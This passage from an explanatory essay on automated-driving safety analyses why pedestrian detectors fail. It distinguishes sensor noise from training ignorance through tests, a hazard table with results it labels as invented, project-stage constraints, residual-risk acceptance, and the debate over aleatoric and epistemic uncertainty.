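The labels are another source of error. If annotators use the thermal images to locate the pedestrians, the thermal camera is bound to do well, and anyone it fails to show will be missing from the count. For a fair comparison, the positions must come from another source, such as satellite receivers that the test participants carry. A small trial of any new sensor may also underestimate its benefit.

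Even if adding a sensor improves detection, that doesn't prove noise caused the original failure. A lidar may register a solid object where the man in the wheelchair is sitting, although the camera image already showed him clearly. The lidar would then be an expensive substitute for training images, so engineers should interpret the improvement together with the same-inputs test.

### Clustering

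To find clusters, engineers compare miss rates across weather, light, road type, speed and distance. Adee and colleagues compared them by position, dividing the car's surroundings into 20 by 10 m cells and estimating how often their lidar missed an object in each. The lidar performed better near the car, and slightly worse in front and on the right than elsewhere. Their method can also produce a separate map for a given condition, such as rain or partial occlusion. However, such a map can only show factors that were recorded. Two experts chose the factors for this study, and most of the recordings came from motorways around Stuttgart.

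When conditions tend to occur together, an engineer can restrict the wrong one. Suppose a car misses 20 percent of pedestrians in fog and 1 percent in clear air, and darkness makes no difference. It has 1,000 encounters by day, 50 of them in fog, and 1,000 at night, 200 of them in fog. It misses about 2 percent by day and 4.8 percent at night. An engineer who compared only day and night might ban night driving, which would remove half of the encounters and still leave the car driving in daytime fog.

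Misses can also cluster by chance. If engineers examine 40 irrelevant attributes and accept any difference that would arise by chance one time in 20, they should expect two false discoveries. They can test a suspected cluster on new recordings. A real cluster shows which restriction would help but not why. For example, misses can cluster in fog because the images are uninformative or because the training set contained little fog.

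### A hazard table for the car

The table applies the tests to six failures. The test results are invented, but they are plausible given the physics and the experiments described earlier. "Inputs fixed" means the network has to work with the baseline inputs, while "inputs open" means engineers can also change the sensors, their position or the preprocessing.

| Failure | First label | Test result | Measure, inputs fixed | Measure, inputs open | New hazard |
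|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog hides the pedestrian | Noise | Annotators miss her too; more images don't help, but a gated camera does; misses cluster in fog | Slow down in fog or stay out of it | Add a gated camera and slow down less | A following car hits the slow car, or the network relies on an iced-up gated camera |
| The network misses a wheelchair user in clear light | Ignorance | Annotators see him; more motorway images don't help, but images from town centres do | Collect images from town centres | The same | Retraining makes the network worse at detecting others |
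| Downsampling erases a distant figure | Noise | Annotators miss the figure in the small image but find it in the original | Drive more slowly | Process the centre of the image at full resolution | Extra computation delays braking |
| Spray covers both sensors | Two unrelated failures | Both fail in the same seconds, behind lorries on wet roads; a sensor mounted higher keeps working | Keep a longer distance on wet roads | Move one sensor or fit washers | The moved sensor has a new blind spot |
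| A visible pedestrian steps out unexpectedly | Ignorance | People watching the same video predict no better; neither more data nor added sensors help; cases cluster at kerbs | Slow down near people at the kerb | The same | Needless braking leads to rear-end collisions |
| A new thermal camera fails on a hot road | Noise | Annotators miss her in the thermal image but see her in the ordinary one | Record hot days with both cameras | The same | The network learns to distrust thermal images on cold nights too |

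If the sensors and operational design domain can still change, engineers can assign different measures to fog, downsampling and spray. An engineer who treated both as fixed would design the car to tolerate the loss of information in all three cases, even though at least part of that loss is preventable.

Seeing the distant figure in more detail doesn't require new hardware. With the camera from the earlier example, the central 640 pixels of the original image cover about 22 degrees, or a strip 38 m wide 100 m away. The software can pass this strip to the network at full resolution, along with the reduced image of the whole scene. If the second image takes another 50 milliseconds to process, a car at 100 km/h travels 1.4 m further before it reacts. That is a small drawback compared with seeing the figure at three times the height in pixels.

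Spray from a single lorry can blind both sensors. The first label hides this common cause, but the clustering test reveals it. While the sensors and domain can still change, engineers can place one sensor out of the spray's reach.

The measure for the pedestrian who steps out stays the same because no sensor detects a decision she has not yet made. The tests are still worthwhile because, under the first label, the manufacturer might have spent a year collecting videos of pedestrians at kerbs, when the useful change is in the planner.

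The hot-road example shows why the baseline has to list every input. The failure is noise-driven if the thermal camera is the only input, because the warm asphalt hides the person. If the system also has the ordinary camera, the failure on a clear day is ignorance-driven, because the ordinary image shows her and the network gave it too little weight. Both images may be uninformative on a foggy night when the road is still warm, so that case needs its own row.

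### Project stage and authority

The inputs are open only to some people and only for some time. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of sensor suites and domains that a team can still choose. The lowest noise it can reach is

$$A_{\min}(\mathcal{C}) = \min_{(S,D)\,\in\,\mathcal{C}} A(S,D).$$

As with acquisition classes, removing options can raise this minimum but never lower it. In the earlier example with fog in half of all frames, a team at the concept stage that could choose the hypothetical perfect sensor would reach zero. Once the hardware is fixed, a team that can still keep the car off the road on most foggy nights reaches 0.02 bits, and one that can only collect training data reaches 0.23 bits. Each team may correctly call its remaining uncertainty irreducible, given its options.

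At the concept stage, even the car's functions can still change. Werling and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the developers of a traffic-jam system consider automatic lane changes. They calculate the failure rate that the risk budget allows, find it unrealistically low for the sensors they plan to use, and drop the function. The conclusion depends on those sensors, so developers on a later project with better rear-facing sensors would have to repeat the calculation.

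After the hardware is fixed, the team can still change the training data, the software, the speed and the domain. Software includes preprocessing, so the full-resolution strip remains possible if the computer has spare capacity. Once the cars are on the road, an update can still change all of these, but a new sensor requires a retrofit. If nobody runs the added-sensor test in time, a failure cause that needed another camera can therefore lead to a permanent restriction. The test belongs at the concept stage, before the network is finished, so engineers have to run it with a prototype or an existing detector.

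Different companies may control the choice of sensors and the choice of operational design domain. A supplier that delivers a camera with its detection network may have to call the fog noise irreducible because its contract covers only those two components. The vehicle maker can add radar or a gated camera, and the operator of a robotaxi fleet can keep the cars at the depot in fog. If the supplier describes the noise only as "irreducible", the vehicle maker may conclude that nobody can reduce it, although the term reflects only the supplier's options.

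What the companies need to tell each other follows from the calculations they have to make. Suppose the supplier reports only the average miss rate from the earlier fog example, 2.9 percent. If the vehicle maker sells the car in a region where fog accounts for three tenths of the encounters instead of one tenth, the car will miss 6.7 percent. The vehicle maker can calculate this only from the separate rates for clear air (1 percent) and fog (20 percent). It also needs:

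- the baseline and the results of the four tests, to judge whether a different sensor or more data would help;
- the misses on individual, time-stamped encounters, because averages don't show how often the camera fails together with another sensor;
- the conditions the supplier has not tested.

In return, the supplier needs to know how often each condition occurs in the planned domain, how many false alarms the planner can accept, and which other sensors the car will carry. It also needs to know about apparently minor changes, such as a tinted windscreen or stronger image compression, because they alter the input.

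Changing any part of the baseline reopens the rows that depend on it. Extending the domain to mountain roads reopens every row that includes an assumption about fog, and a new camera chip reopens every row that includes a test result from the old one. A row can also become outdated even if the car stays the same. For example, if engineers rejected a thermal camera because of its price, that reason no longer holds when the price falls.

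Experience on the road may also contradict the analysis. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a team works around the clock to examine every emergency stopping manoeuvre in the customer fleet. If unexpected clusters appear on certain stretches of road, the manufacturer immediately shuts the system down there. This narrows the domain within hours and gives engineers time to find out whether the cause is noise or ignorance.

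### Choosing among measures that would all work

If several measures would each reduce a risk far enough, the tests don't settle the choice between them. Their costs often depend on the domain. Suppose a robotaxi drives 4,000 hours a year and earns 10 euros an hour, and a 1,000-euro sensor would make it safe enough to drive in fog. If a tenth of those hours are foggy, staying at the depot in fog loses 4,000 euros a year, and the sensor pays for itself in three months. If only one hour in a thousand is foggy, the sensor takes 25 years to pay for itself, and it makes more sense to stay at the depot in fog.

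Delay also matters, because a sensor that reaches the fleet in two years prevents nothing before then. If the cars encounter 500 pedestrians a month in fog and miss 20 percent of them, they will miss 2,400 in those two years. The manufacturer can lower the speed limit in fog now and raise it once the sensor has proved effective.

Werling and colleagues analyse a case in which the obvious measures have unacceptable side effects. A car in a traffic jam follows another vehicle, which swerves around a third one that is partly blocking the lane. In their simulation, which uses illustrative figures, this scenario alone leads to about 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours, more than seven times the rate they assume for human drivers in all scenarios together. Much of the delay before braking comes from a filter that waits for a detection to persist. They keep the filter because removing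 it would increase false braking. Lowering the system's maximum speed would make it unavailable too often. They then find that the blocking vehicle usually comes from a congested neighbouring lane, so they limit how much faster than that lane the car may drive. This limit restricts the car only where the danger arises and does not rely on improving the sensors or the network.

For any such choice, they warn that reducing the risk in the most dangerous scenario by 10 percent can be worth more than reducing it by 90 percent in a harmless one. They also warn that a car that reacts more readily in a rare, dangerous scenario may react wrongly during the rest of the drive.

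A common acceptance criterion, the positive risk balance, requires the automated car to cause fewer injuries than human drivers would. Werling and colleagues note that narrowing the domain can make this criterion stricter if people have fewer accidents in the smaller domain. Suppose human drivers cause 10 injuries in 100 million hours, 4 of them during the 10 million hours with fog. Without fog, they cause 6 injuries in 90 million hours, or 6.7 per 100 million. Excluding fog removes many of the car's misses but also lowers its permitted injury rate by a third.

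### Accepting a residual risk

Some risk remains after all these measures, and even if it is irreducible, it may be too large to accept. Werling and colleagues accept the risk that a tree falls between their car and the vehicle ahead, and require no reaction from the system, because this would cause only about 6 severe injuries in 10 billion hours, 0.4 percent of the assumed human rate. If trees fell a thousand times as often, each fall would be just as unpredictable, but the risk would be unacceptable.

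The second reason is that uncertainty is irreducible only relative to the sensors and domain the manufacturer chose. A company that fits only one camera can't present that camera's limits as unavoidable, just as it couldn't fit weak brakes and call the stopping distance irreducible. It has to show why it didn't choose a different sensor or a narrower domain.

Accepting a risk also means judging what other people may be exposed to. *What's Really Different with AI?* notes that developers must prove the residual risk acceptable or reasonable with respect "to valid societal or moral concepts". The pedestrian in the fog did not agree to the choice of sensors and gains nothing from the money saved. Measuring entropy cannot determine whether the risk to her is reasonable.

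A defensible entry in the safety case gives the estimated risk and its uncertainty, the baseline, the alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them, and the changes that would require revisiting the decision. It also names who made the decision, because a supplier cannot accept a risk on behalf of a vehicle maker that had better options.

### The objection that the distinction is not crucial

Werling and colleagues write that distinguishing epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty can be hard in some situations "but is also not crucial". Both kinds can be expressed as probabilities and combined into one estimate of risk. This objection is serious because their framework helped a real system gain approval, and because a pedestrian is equally hurt whether the car failed to detect her because of noise or a lack of knowledge.

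The objection is right that an estimate has to include both. Li and colleagues demonstrate this with a structure that fails when the load on it exceeds its resistance. The resistance has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. If these four figures are exact, the probability of failure is

$$P_f = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{50-20}{\sqrt{10^2+4^2}}\right) \approx 0.0027,$$

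where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If each of the four figures is itself uncertain, with a standard deviation of 20 percent of its value, the expected probability of failure is 0.022, about eight times as high. An analyst who counted only the random variation would badly underestimate the risk.

However, the single figure of 0.022 doesn't show what to do next, so Li and colleagues also calculate the range of plausible failure probabilities. This range initially runs from about 2 in 100 million to 16 percent (with 95 percent probability). After they add five measurements each of load and resistance, the spread relative to the mean falls by 63 percent, but the range now runs from 0.4 to 24 percent because the measurements indicate a weaker structure and a heavier load than assumed. The measurements improve the estimate but don't change the structure's chance of collapse.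 Reducing that chance would take a stronger beam or a lighter load. Li and colleagues warn that merging the two kinds of uncertainty into one number hides this difference from decision-makers.

For a car, too, "data" can mean either test data or training data. In the three-sensor example from Werling and colleagues, the misses themselves are aleatoric, and only the uncertainty about how often they happen is epistemic. In this usage, a miss in fog and a miss of a wheelchair user are both aleatoric, since each is an event with some probability. More test data would improve the estimate of the miss rate without changing the rate itself. More training data could change the miss rate for wheelchair users, but not the miss rate in fog.

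Two networks with the same estimated risk can require different measures to reduce it. Suppose one network misses 2 percent of pedestrians, all of them hidden by fog, and another misses 2 percent, all of them wheelchair users in clear light. If the encounters are equally dangerous, the estimated risk is the same. Adding training images from town centres might remove nearly all of the second network's misses but none of the first's, while a gated camera would help mainly in fog.

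Werling and colleagues partly concede this. They add that the distinction helps in understanding and addressing uncertainties, and they use it in their sensitivity analysis to show where the system needs more data and where it needs improvement, which they equate with reducing aleatoric uncertainty. But "improve the system" covers both a new sensor and a better-trained network, and the four tests are needed to choose between them.

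Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012), in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, show how much the labels can affect a result in a study of nuclear power plants. They modelled the pressure at which a cracked pipe weld would burst after 60 years, classified the same uncertain quantities in eight different ways, and simulated nine million burst pressures for each classification. The pooled results for each classification had virtually identical distributions. They then averaged over the aleatory variation alone and calculated a conservative value that this average would exceed with 95 percent probability. That value differed by more than 30 MPa between classifications, about twice the pipe's operating pressure.

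The objection therefore holds for decisions that depend only on the pooled risk. A manufacturer deciding whether to release a finished car that can no longer be changed can compare the pooled risk with its acceptance criterion and ignore the labels. Li and colleagues likewise accept that an expected value is enough for some decisions. They see little practical benefit in reducing epistemic uncertainty if a designer cares only about the upper limit of the failure probability and the reduction would not change that limit.

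One measure can work for both kinds of failure. Slowing down in fog protects a pedestrian whether the image contains no trace of her or the network never learned to recognise a faint trace. On the road, the useful question is often whether resolving an uncertainty would change what the car does (*Not All Uncertainty Matters*, 2026). If the car should brake in either case, it does not need to work out the cause first. Engineers need to know the cause later, when they decide whether to buy gated cameras or record more foggy nights.
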